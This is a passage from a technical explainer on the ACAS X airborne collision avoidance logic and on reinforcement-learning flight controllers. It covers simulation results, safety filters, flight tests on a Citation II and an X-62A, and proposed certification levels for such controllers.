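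The alert itself accounts for 0.01 of the descend advisory's 0.012, so the value does not mean a 1.2% chance of an NMAC. The reward for seconds without an advisory could offset other costs, but by at most 0.004 over the table's full 40 seconds, so the chance of an NMAC after the descend advisory is at most about 0.6%. The 0.013 for no advisory also includes the cost of alerts that may become necessary later.

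Some of the most dangerous states produce no alert. If closest approach is 5 seconds away or less, the modelled pilot cannot respond in time. When an NMAC is certain, staying silent has an expected cost of about 1.00 and alerting has one of 1.01, so the system stays silent. It chooses by comparing the expected costs of the actions, so a high expected cost does not by itself trigger an alert. Real pilots sometimes respond sooner, and when the designers include that possibility in the model, alerts continue closer to the collision.

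The pilot's delay also affects how early a useful alert must come. An aircraft in level flight that accelerates upwards at a quarter of g until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 5.6 seconds to rise 100 feet, or 10.6 seconds with the 5-second delay. If the intruder stays level at the same altitude, a first alert less than 10.6 seconds before closest approach cannot produce the required separation without strengthening.

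It can also be better to delay an alert. When an intruder is almost level with the aircraft but still well ahead, the prototype waits to see whether the intruder will end up above or below. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the intruder moves away and no alert is needed. Waiting then reduces the expected cost of alerting by 0.005, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an NMAC by less than half a percentage point. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

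### One million encounters

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated the prototype and TCAS on one million head-on encounters:

| Event | Prototype | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthenings | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The prototype had far fewer NMACs than TCAS and 31% fewer alerts, although it strengthened its advisories more than twice as often. Its three NMACs are too few to give a precise ratio. The 95% range for the prototype's true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 NMACs per million encounters, so TCAS had somewhere between 19 and 270 times as many.

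The test also favoured the prototype because the aircraft moved exactly as the prototype's model assumed. The researchers aimed the aircraft at each other so that, without avoidance, they would have passed within 100 feet vertically in about 13% of encounters. They describe the encounter model as a stress test and warn that it does not estimate performance in real airspace.

An engineer who compared average costs could miss a fifty-fold increase in NMACs. Excluding the small reward, the prototype's costs were 6,904 for alerts, 837 for strengthenings, 96 for reversals and 3 for NMACs. With 169 NMACs and otherwise the same record, its total cost would have been only 2% higher.

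The remedy is to calculate a second value function for the finished policy, in which an NMAC has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Each entry is then the probability of an NMAC from that state, like an undiscounted cost value function. The researchers calculated it for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds. They estimated that simulating encounters from each state would take 17 years, even at one minute per state. The calculation can also use a different model of aircraft motion from the one that produced the policy, which shows where modelling errors would be most dangerous.

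### Choosing the price of an alert

The researchers had chosen the costs "somewhat arbitrarily". To see the effect of the alert cost, they varied it from 0 to 1, recalculated the table each time and measured how often the system alerted and how often it avoided an NMAC. Plotting these two rates against each other gives a safety curve. When the alert cost is near 0, the system alerts in nearly every encounter and is very safe, but when it is close to the cost of an NMAC, the system seldom alerts and more NMACs occur.

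A designer can use the curve to find the lowest alert rate that meets a required level of safety, then choose the alert cost that produces that rate. This is a manual search for a Lagrange multiplier, with the alert cost acting as the multiplier. The prototype's curve showed that the system could match or exceed the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts.

The trade-off also appeared in a more realistic test, which used encounters generated from a statistical model of US radar data. The researchers tested a version of the prototype that guards against errors in its model by assuming the worst of three levels of random acceleration. Raising the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the share of encounters with an alert from 96% to 83% but made NMACs ten times as frequent. Even then, there were about a quarter as many NMACs as with TCAS.

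### Uncertain paths, pilots and sensors

When aircraft can turn, nobody knows the time to closest approach in advance. Adding the horizontal positions and speeds to the table would make it larger than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos instead calculated two smaller tables, which together take up about 500 megabytes. The first gives the cost of each advisory for each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The second gives the probability of each such time, based on the current distance, relative speed and direction. For each advisory, the system multiplies the cost at each time by the probability of that time and adds the results. This works because the advisories are all vertical and are assumed not to affect horizontal motion.

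The probabilities mainly reduce unnecessary alerts. In a million simulated three-dimensional encounters, the system had 2 NMACs and 540,113 alerts. When it instead used a single estimate of the time (distance divided by closing speed), it had 1 NMAC but 939,745 alerts. The single estimate treats an aircraft that will pass well to one side as if it were on a collision course.

Pilots also vary in how they respond to advisories. In a later version, the modelled pilot starts to follow a first advisory with probability 1/6 in each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. The system compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory and updates the probability that the pilot is complying. When the researchers tested a table based on a fixed delay with variable pilots, it produced more NMACs. Tables based on variable pilots were less sensitive to differences in pilot response. TCAS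 assumes a fixed response, and in 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision.

The system accounts for sensor error when it looks up costs in the table. It keeps a probability for each state the aircraft might be in, weights the stored costs by these probabilities, and picks the advisory with the lowest total. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft is in a safe state, where staying silent costs 0 and advising a climb costs 0.01, and a 40% chance that it is in a dangerous state, where staying silent costs 0.10 and advising a climb costs 0.02. Staying silent then costs 0.04 on average and advising a climb costs 0.014, so the system tells the pilot to climb. A system that considered only the most likely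 state would have stayed silent.

This method, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it never chooses an action to gain information. That does little harm here, since an advisory hardly affects what the sensors can measure.

The researchers tested the method with errors typical of TCAS sensors, such as a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the direction of the intruder. They again used encounters based on radar data:

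| Result | Prototype | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 100,000 encounters | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Encounters with an alert | 20% | 50% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.08% | 0.33% |

The advantage in NMACs is now a factor of two, compared with about 56 in the head-on test. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the method achieves, though it still comes from simulations. In head-on encounters, a large error in direction could also make the prototype misjudge the intruder's path and fail to alert.

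### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Near mid-air collisions are too rare in radar recordings to estimate directly how well a system prevents them, so engineers use an encounter model, which generates realistic pairs of flight paths at random. For ACAS X, they built new models from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues describe one part that generates the starting conditions, preserving relationships such as aircraft flying faster at higher altitudes, and a linked part that generates the changes from one step to the next. For aircraft under air traffic control, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions to one pilot often depend on the other aircraft.

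The main safety score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine out of ten NMACs. Earlier studies of TCAS found a ratio of about 1/8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 1/62 when both do and both crews follow its instructions. The collision risk is lower than the NMAC risk because fewer than one in ten NMACs is estimated to be a collision.

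By 2012 the development team had compared ACAS X with TCAS using encounter models, stress tests and more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47%, from a risk ratio of 0.090 to 0.048, and reduced alerts by 40%. TCAS had issued many of the avoided alerts while aircraft were safely separated. For example, in encounters where aircraft intentionally flew 500 feet apart vertically, ACAS X issued 18,598 alerts, compared with 42,079 for TCAS.

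On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 10,363 alerts, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The team had not included such approaches in the model used to calculate the table, so two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways looked like a possible collision. The values were optimal for that model, but it did not account for both pilots' intention to stay on their own approach.

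### Fifteen months of tuning

After each set of simulations, the team changed the system and tested it again. According to Katz and colleagues, this tuning took 15 months. Engineers made some changes by hand and found others with an automatic search. Because each full evaluation took a lot of computation, they could use a surrogate model to predict from earlier results how a new set of costs would perform, then run full simulations only for promising candidates.

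Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations may also weigh a nuisance alert differently against a small increase in risk. Preference elicitation methods estimate these weights from a series of comparisons, which is easier for people than stating a number such as 0.01.

Some requirements are hard to include in the table, so ACAS X adds online costs to the values after looking them up. A large online cost on "descend" can prevent that advisory near the ground. When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower transponder address selects its advisory first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other aircraft then adds a large cost to every climb advisory.

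The backward calculation does not include online costs, so a stored value may be based on a later descent that an online cost will prevent. The same problem arises with a safety filter that was absent when a critic learned its values. As an alternative, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mention adding height above the ground to the state and penalising low descents in the table. The values would then reflect the restriction, but the table would be many times larger.

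With several intruders, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately. For each advisory, it takes the highest cost across the intruders, then selects the advisory with the lowest result. This avoids adding state variables for every aircraft, but it can be too optimistic, like the separate obstacle values that Jang and Xiao tested.

Flight tests revealed problems that simulation had missed. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. Crews then used it across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its early traffic warnings and in how it tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues say the scripted flights were too few to demonstrate the required level of safety. They served mainly to find faults and check the simulations.

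### Replacing the table with a neural network

The table has to fit in the aircraft's onboard memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce its values in less space. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes this compression as part of modern implementations, but Katz and colleagues present it as recent research and describe the ACAS X logic as a numeric table.

A network can match the table closely on average and still produce different advisories. In the prototype's example encounter, the costs of the best two actions differ by 0.001, while costs elsewhere in the table reach about 1. An error of 0.1% of that range could cancel the descend advisory. The network therefore has to preserve the order of the actions, especially near the boundary between alerting and not alerting.

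Formal verification tries to prove that a property of the network holds for every input in a region. Testing every point in the original grid cannot prove this, because the network's output can change between points. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. The compressed ACAS X tables became one of the first applications of neural network verification, which researchers have since used on other safety-critical systems.

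It is difficult to state a property that a good policy should satisfy. If the check above covered every level encounter, the prototype's exact table would fail it, because the table gives no advisory when the intruder is far away or when the pilot has no time to respond. The opposite property, that the network always advises a descent when the intruder is above, can also fail once the aircraft is no longer level. An aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute may have too little time to reverse and pass below an intruder slightly above it, in which case the table correctly advises a climb. A verifier would report these cases as violations, although the property is wrong and the advice is right. A network that passes the check may still alert too late, unless another property covers timing.

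Researchers have also applied other formal methods to collision avoidance logic, including hybrid systems modelling, which combines the aircraft's continuous motion with the sudden changes caused by advisories.

Deep reinforcement learning would remove the need for a grid. The network would learn the costs from simulated encounters, and the designer could include more state variables. Katz and colleagues warn that these methods are often brittle and need careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe. One likely reason is that a policy as safe as the prototype would almost never fail in ordinary simulated encounters, so the network would have few failures to learn from. Tuning the costs would also be slower, because each new set would require another training run, whereas the prototype's table took less than a minute to recalculate.

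### The variants and their status in 2026

ACAS X is now a family of systems. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe develop its technical standards, which include the logic that manufacturers must implement.

| Variant | Intended use | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aircraft that now carry TCAS | DO-385A / ED-256A |
| ACAS Xo | Special procedures such as closely spaced runway operations | Same documents as Xa |
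| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | DO-386 / ED-275 |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | DO-396 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Draft ED-354 |

ACAS Xa is the furthest along of the ACAS X variants. Its first standard appeared in 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the system in 2022. EUROCAE approved a revised standard in June 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance*. The FAA has issued a technical order that manufacturers can follow to build approved equipment. In Europe, EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed rules for introducing the system.

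The standard for ACAS Xu dates from December 2020. It covers horizontal as well as vertical advisories, since many unmanned aircraft cannot climb fast enough to rely on vertical manoeuvres alone. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced an assessment of whether the American standard for ACAS sXu would work in the European Union.

ACAS Xr was still a draft in spring 2026, when EUROCAE invited comments on it in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026). Sagetech, an equipment manufacturer, has flown a prototype that uses radar on the aircraft and on the ground.

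Interest in ACAS Xr grew after a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, even though TCAS worked as designed. Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that investigators found ACAS Xr would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, instead of about one. Under the prototype's assumptions, a pilot needs five seconds to begin a manoeuvre, which would have left only about three to gain separation.

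The accident also led to proposals to require the newer system. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a US bill that would set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa in aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, objected that an early version did not fully carry out its recommendations, for example because it required only a study of whether ACAS Xa could keep giving alerts at lower altitudes. Legislators revised the bill in March 2026. In November, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the House and Senate had agreed to require equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, while provisions on military aviation were still under negotiation.

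## Learned flight controllers in simulation, in flight and before the regulator

Unlike ACAS X, which only advises a pilot, a learned flight controller moves the control surfaces itself, often 50 or more times a second, and nobody reviews each command. Since 2022 such controllers have flown on a business jet and a fighter as well as in simulators. In most of these projects, the learned part plays little part in enforcing the most important limits, such as avoiding a stall and staying clear of the ground. Engineers instead rely on a rule that ends the episode, a separate filter, or a crew flying in plenty of empty airspace.

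### A cost limit that covers only the control surfaces

*Online Safe Flight Control Method Based on Constraint Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a variant of CPO to a simulated drone that has to follow commanded pitch and yaw angles. The policy sets the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The cost at each step is proportional to how far these surfaces have moved since the previous step, and the total cost is limited to 8. Stall and ground proximity are handled through the reward rather than this cost. The episode ends with a reward of −10 if the angle of attack passes 0.5 radians (29 degrees) or the drone descends below 2 metres.

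The cost value function in this design therefore predicts only future control-surface movement. It would be close to zero for a drone descending into the ground with its controls held still. Only the reward critic can reflect a crash, through the −10 penalty and the tracking reward lost afterwards. Whether the penalty is large enough to discourage crashes depends on the size of that tracking reward.

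The method loosens the cost limit early in training and tightens it later. It learned to track about as well as TRPO, with less control-surface movement, while ordinary CPO and PPO failed to learn the task. The researchers then simulated 100 flights of 30 seconds each, with random aerodynamic errors and a steady wind of 5 to 60 metres per second. Stable flights were scored for control quality on how well they met a set of response targets, and unstable flights scored zero. The fixed policy scored 82.5 out of 100 overall, and a version that resumed learning whenever the attitude error passed a threshold scored 100.

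A perfect score means that all 100 flights were stable, but they total only 50 minutes of flight. By the rule of three, the chance of instability in a similar flight could still be as high as 3%. A steady wind is also an easier test than gusts. The result is good evidence that online learning improved tracking in this simulator, but the control-quality score doesn't measure how often the controller violates safety constraints.

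### Recovering from a spin

In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) trained a policy to bring a simulated F-18 out of a spin using its three control surfaces at a fixed throttle. While the aircraft rotates quickly, the policy receives only a penalty, which grows with the square of the rotation rate. Once the rotation is slow, the policy also earns bonuses for holding the target angles. If the aircraft leaves its flight envelope or strays far from the target, the episode ends with a reward of −1,000.

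Because the rewards during a spin are negative, ending the episode early could give a higher return, as it did in the path-following example. At the fastest rotation from which training starts, the penalty is about 7 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, spinning at that rate forever would return about −690, so a crash penalty of 1,000 is large enough to make leaving the envelope the worse option. But ignoring the smaller terms in the reward, spinning forever at more than about 180 degrees per second would return less than leaving the envelope at once.

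The discounting is a bigger weakness. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of one second. If the aircraft will leave its envelope in 10 seconds, the penalty of 1,000 lowers the present value by only 0.04. The critic's value estimate therefore barely reflects a departure until it is imminent.

Sayyed and Sinha do not rely on the learned policy alone. They add a sliding-mode controller, a conventional feedback law that pushes the aircraft back whenever its error strays from a chosen path towards zero. Their stability proof requires

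ζε > δ + d

where ε is the minimum strength of this push, ζ is the share of authority the feedback has, δ is the largest error that the learned policy can introduce, and d is the largest outside disturbance. The experiments switch ζ between two values. If any of the three controlled angles is more than about 3 degrees from its target, ζ is 1. Otherwise ζ is 0 and the learned policy flies alone. With ζ at 0, the left side of the inequality is zero and the condition cannot hold. Near the target, the design relies on the observation that the policy's errors stay small there, and on the feedback returning if they do not.

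A filter also keeps each surface command within its deflection and rate limits, for example between −25 and +10 degrees for the elevator. This protects the actuators, but commands within these limits can still stall the aircraft.

In 1,000 runs from random starting conditions, the combined controller mostly finished within half a degree of its 20-degree target angle of attack. In a separate comparison, the policy alone recovered slightly faster, but its commands chattered. The sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. These results come from a single training run. Sayyed and Sinha also acknowledge that the filter accounts for part of the difference between the combined controller and the policy alone, which had no filter.

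The researchers measured the error in the 1,000 runs only at the end of each recovery. They also set no limit on height loss, so a recovery that used 3,000 metres would still count as accurate. Each simulation starts at an altitude of zero and lets the aircraft sink below it, so that the researchers can read off the height lost. The experiment shows that the combined controller can stop a spin in the model, but not that the policy keeps the aircraft within a flight envelope.

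### Filters around controllers that adapt

Some controllers keep learning in flight to cope with damage or an inaccurate model. This makes limits harder to enforce, because the policy keeps changing after engineers have tested it.

Delft University of Technology has developed a family of such controllers. Incremental dual heuristic programming continually fits a simple local model of the aircraft and uses it to update both the policy and the critic, often reaching good control within seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* adds a safety layer that keeps the aircraft inside a preset envelope. In three experiments with a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation II, the controller with the layer failed less often and was less sensitive to its learning settings than the one without it. The policy was learning in both cases, so the improvement is evidence that the layer helps.

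In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) separate learning from safety completely. A conventional controller flies a simulated fixed-wing drone, and a learned policy adjusts estimates of how the real aircraft differs from the model. The reward penalises the mismatch between expected and actual motion, as well as large or abrupt corrections, but contains no envelope limit. Instead, a control barrier function filter limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees, and the roll, pitch and yaw rates to 100, 60 and 50 degrees per second.

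A filter can cause an adaptive controller to learn a false correction. Suppose the controller commands a roll acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared and the filter permits only 4. The learned part would treat the missing 6 as a defect in the aircraft and increase the command. Raguse and colleagues prevent this by passing the filter's correction to the model of expected motion, so that the expected acceleration also drops to 4 and there is no mismatch to correct. When they left this step out, the learned estimates grew until they reached their permitted bounds.

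The same step also removes the limits from the learned values. Nothing in this reward would lead a critic to give a lower value to a drone at 29 degrees of bank than to one in level flight, as long as both move as expected. If the filter failed, nothing in the policy would enforce the limits.

Raguse and colleagues tested the design in one scenario, with changes of heading, height and speed. With the conventional controller alone, the drone exceeded the bank limit. With the full design, the filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds, when the commands would have broken the limits, and the drone stayed within them. The filter's guarantee requires a known bound on how fast the model error can change. It also doesn't cover the angle of attack, which the researchers assume another control loop keeps stable. A pitch limit does not prevent a stall, because an aircraft with its nose 20 degrees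 up can be climbing safely or already stalled.

Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trained a population of policies by combining ordinary reinforcement learning with selection and mutation. Their controller tracked the commanded attitude better than a standard deep reinforcement learning controller in nine of ten simulated cases, which included faults and changed flight conditions, and its commands were smoother. Accurate tracking after a fault may prevent an accident, but it does not measure how often the aircraft left its envelope.

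### Twenty-one trials on a Cessna Citation

Neural networks that adapt in flight predate these studies. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a conventional control law combined with a network that learned online. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the network improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. The programme also raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009, NASA began a new project to find adaptive designs that engineers could validate.

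*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes flight tests of online reinforcement learning on a Citation II, which Delft operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The aircraft falls under the European rules for large aeroplanes. In each trial, the controller had to follow either a commanded pitch rate with the elevator or a commanded roll rate with the ailerons and rudder. The other axis stayed at its trimmed setting.

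The controller began every trial knowing nothing about the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the computer moved the surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a linear model of the response. It then learned a value function, which here is a predicted cost, and chose surface movements to reduce it. The cost of a step has the form

cost = Q × (rate error)² + R × (control effort)²

with Q = 50 and R = 1 for pitch. The discount factor was 0.4, so an error five steps ahead counted for 1% of its size.

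Attitude, airspeed and altitude do not appear in this cost, so an aircraft that accurately followed its pitch-rate command into a stall would have a low predicted cost throughout. The team relied on test procedures to keep the Citation away from a stall. Before each flight, they agreed the dimensions of the test airspace with the pilots and the edges of the usable envelope with the technicians. These limits determined the longest permitted trial. The team chose commands that would keep the aircraft inside the airspace, and pilots trimmed it before engaging the controller. The trials took place between about 2,000 and 3,650 metres, at 91 to 106 metres per second.

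The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, and 16 met the design specification. At first the computer fitted the model, trained the controller and tested it in separate stages, freezing the results of each stage before starting the next. Ten trials were flown this way, and five failed. In two of the failures the learned model had the wrong sign, so the controller acted as if the elevator worked backwards. The other three were roll trials in which the aircraft oscillated or drifted away from level flight.

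A value function can mislead even when the learning rule is correct, if the model has the wrong sign for a control's effect. If the model predicts that raising the elevator lowers the nose, the controller tries to correct a low nose by lowering the elevator, and the nose drops further. The predicted cost of that action is small because the action would be correct for the aircraft in the model.

The remaining 11 trials all met the specification. In these trials, modelling, training and control ran at the same time after the initial pattern, so the computer could keep correcting its model. The team had also learned from the earlier flights which test signals and durations worked, so the new method may not fully explain the result. Even if the 11 trials were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%. The specification was fairly lenient, since the first trial passed despite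 an oscillating response.

The controller adapted to deliberate changes to the aircraft's configuration. It still followed roll commands with the landing gear down, with flaps at 15 degrees and with flaps at 40 degrees, though the aircraft oscillated slightly at 40 degrees. These changes stood in for faults, but the crew made each one before engaging the controller, which then learned from scratch. A failure in the middle of a turn would be a harder test.

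The successful trials show that the controller can learn to follow rate commands on a real aircraft within about a minute. They provide little evidence about envelope limits, because the controller does not represent them. The five failures are better evidence for the safeguards, because testing continued after each one. This suggests that the altitude, short trials and crew limited the effects of the controller's errors.

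### Clearing the controller for flight

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team decided the controller was ready. The team ran it first against a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, then as the actual flight code, then on real-time hardware, and finally on the parked Citation with its real sensors and actuators.

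They also searched for the aircraft on which the controller would perform worst. A genetic algorithm varied the centre of gravity, inertia and aerodynamic coefficients within set ranges, often 10% either way, and kept the combinations with the largest tracking error. The engineers then retuned the controller on the worst aircraft. This search resembles adaptive stress testing, except that it maximises tracking error instead of looking for the most probable failure. It can therefore find a poor response but doesn't estimate its probability.

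The team wrote 15 requirements and checked 11. They left four unchecked:

- acceptable learning in wind and turbulence
- limits on overshoot, response time and steady error
- adaptation after an engine failure
- handling qualities for a pilot

These gaps matter because the controller is mainly meant to save an aircraft after a failure. Konatala and colleagues also report that it cannot handle large changes in flight condition, because its cost function omits airspeed and altitude. They reduced the problem by varying Q with dynamic pressure.

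Learned controllers have also flown small aircraft. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments with attitude control, which the 2019 controller from the first section performed only in simulation.

### Dogfights with a safety pilot

In 2023 machine learning agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a research F-16, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive reinforcement learning training as part of the company's contribution.

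According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that could turn the agents off, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight, according to the 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

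The software kept changing over the 21 flights, so the lack of takeovers is weaker evidence about any single version than 21 independent tests of one policy would be. Such tests would put the chance of needing a takeover below about 13% per flight. Pilots also decide when to take over, and they may do so before any limit is broken or let a brief violation pass.

The switch could have done little in the closest passes, because two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, and the ACAS X prototype allowed five seconds for a pilot to respond. Separation had to come from the planned geometry, the agents or automatic protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the autonomy builds on work such as the F-16's automatic collision avoidance system. The clean record is good evidence that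 the whole arrangement worked, but not of how safe the agents would have been on their own.

### What the authorities have published

A test programme can rely on a trained crew, empty airspace and short trials, but an airline cannot, so a regulator needs evidence about the controller itself. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) reviewed what aviation authorities had published by January 2024 and found no specific guidelines for certifying reinforcement learning.

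EASA's guidance of early 2023 covered only supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, although the agency planned to extend it. It was also limited to systems that assist or work alongside people, which excludes a controller that flies by itself. An earlier EASA document on neural networks assumed that the training data have the right distribution. That assumption is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own data, so a policy that learns to avoid steep climbs stops collecting data on them.

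An FAA research plan for an initial certification framework identified the changing and non-deterministic behaviour of learning algorithms as a difficulty. A NASA report came closer to practical advice for reinforcement learning. It proposed checking the policy's action in each state, checking sequences of actions, monitoring for incorrect actions in operation, and detecting situations absent from training. Konatala and colleagues add that, as of 2024, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace.

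### Grading the evidence by criticality and autonomy

Ribeiro and colleagues propose four levels of certification. The level depends on how severe a failure could be and on how much authority the learned system has. Level D covers minor effects that a human operator can make up for, level C major ones, level B hazardous ones and level A catastrophic ones. An applicant at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it, and should choose the stricter level when in doubt. The lowest and highest levels differ greatly:

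| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of correct decisions in expected cases | For a table, analysis of every state and action; for a neural network, use only in state-action combinations already tested |
| Training environment | A declaration that it fairly represents real operations | The real environment, if safe, or a high-fidelity simulation with every range of uncertainty tested |
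| Aircraft model | A declaration that it is a fair representation | Training on real data from the aircraft, and safeguards if its performance changes |
| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | Also no moves into temporarily bad states, plus safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | A declaration that tests covered a fair number of cases | Tests of the full range and the worst cases, and safeguards that predict hazards |
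| Updates | A declaration that nothing already working gets worse | A new certification after any change |

The proposal rates attitude control as high in criticality but low in autonomy. That rating suits a system that advises a pilot. A controller like the one on the Citation moves the control surfaces itself, and its failure in ordinary service could destroy the aircraft, so level A seems the right comparison.

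The algorithm requirement is easier to meet with a table than with a neural network. Engineers could list the best action in each of the 8.7 million states of the ACAS X prototype. A neural network with continuous inputs almost never receives exactly the same state twice, so a state can count as "already tested" only if it is close to one that was tested. A regulator would have to decide how close it must be, and near a stall boundary a fraction of a degree can change the outcome.

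The ban on temporarily bad states suits normal flight better than recovery. An aircraft in a spin is already in a bad state, and it may have to dive to get out. The upset-recovery policy described in the first section kept the aircraft rolled past the vertical while it restored the flight path. Taken literally, the ban would rule out such policies, even when every alternative ends in a crash. A safety value function is a better test, because it would permit any state from which the aircraft can still avoid the failure set.

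The rule on updates would exclude learning in service at level A. The Citation controller changed its parameters many times a minute throughout a trial, and each change would require a new certification. Level B also requires a new certification after retraining, but the applicant can certify an extension to new situations separately by showing that it leaves existing behaviour unchanged. An online learner could meet such rules only if the applicant certified the learning procedure and the full range of policies it can produce, which is far harder than testing one fixed policy.

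Ribeiro and colleagues present the framework as a starting point and plan to try it on nearly finished applications. Its tables set no failure rate, so a design would still have to meet the existing numerical targets. The required documents can include the critic and the stored training data as well as the policy. This would let a regulator compare the critic's predicted cost with the observed cost instead of judging only the policy's actions.

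### Whether each method supplies the evidence

The methods in the earlier sections meet different parts of these requirements:

| Method | What an applicant can show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Training discouraged the violation | How often the finished policy violates |
| Cost limit | The average violation in simulation is within the limit | Rare failures and conditions outside the simulator |
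| Safety value | Which states lead to an unavoidable violation, according to the model | Proof that the learned boundary is right |
| Filter | Only commands that pass a separate check reach the controls | Proof that the check, its sensors and its fallback work |

Sayyed and Sinha's training penalty of −1,000 shows a regulator what the designers wanted to prevent, but every claim about the trained controller has to be based on tests of it.

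A cost limit at least produces a measurement that could support the lower levels, where an applicant has to show acceptable behaviour in expected operations. The measurement cannot show that a controller meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for the reasons given in the section on limits. It is also useful only if the cost measures the hazard, which surface movement does not.

A safety value function directly matches one of the level A requirements, since it can predict a future violation while the aircraft is still within its limits. Engineers can check the predictions of an exact grid solution state by state, but for a learned critic they would need a bound on its error, which would limit how far they could rely on its warnings.

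The filter is the most promising route to approval because engineers can design a simple monitor and a backup controller by conventional methods and certify those to the strictest standard. The learned policy can then meet a lower standard, because its mistakes no longer reach the controls. Auto GCAS already protects fighters in this way, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Ribeiro and colleagues cite work showing that a low-criticality machine learning system can satisfy current airborne standards under certain assumptions, though only for supervised learning.

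How much this helps depends on how often the policy needs correcting. Suppose a policy gives a command that would destroy the aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours, and the filter misses one such command in a million. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Now suppose the policy learned behind the filter and needs it to block such a command once a minute. To reach the same rate, the filter could miss only one command in 60 billion. The filter would also be the only barrier against a catastrophe, which conflicts with the FAA's rule on single failures. A regulator would therefore want the number of corrections per hour as well as the number of violations, and penalizing corrections during training becomes part of the safety case.

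Failures of the policy and the filter may not be independent. If ice blocks the sensor that measures angle of attack, the policy may raise the nose too far and the filter may approve the command, because both rely on the same wrong reading. A filter can also cause an accident by intervening when it should not, for example by pulling up into another aircraft, so unnecessary interventions need their own limit.

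Engineers want controllers that learn online to save a damaged aircraft because damage makes the existing model of the aircraft wrong. But the filter needs a reliable model to determine which commands are safe. The observer that Raguse and colleagues use can correct the filter's model for errors within known bounds. If the errors exceed those bounds, the filter's guarantee no longer holds, and this happens in the same flight conditions that call for an adaptive controller.
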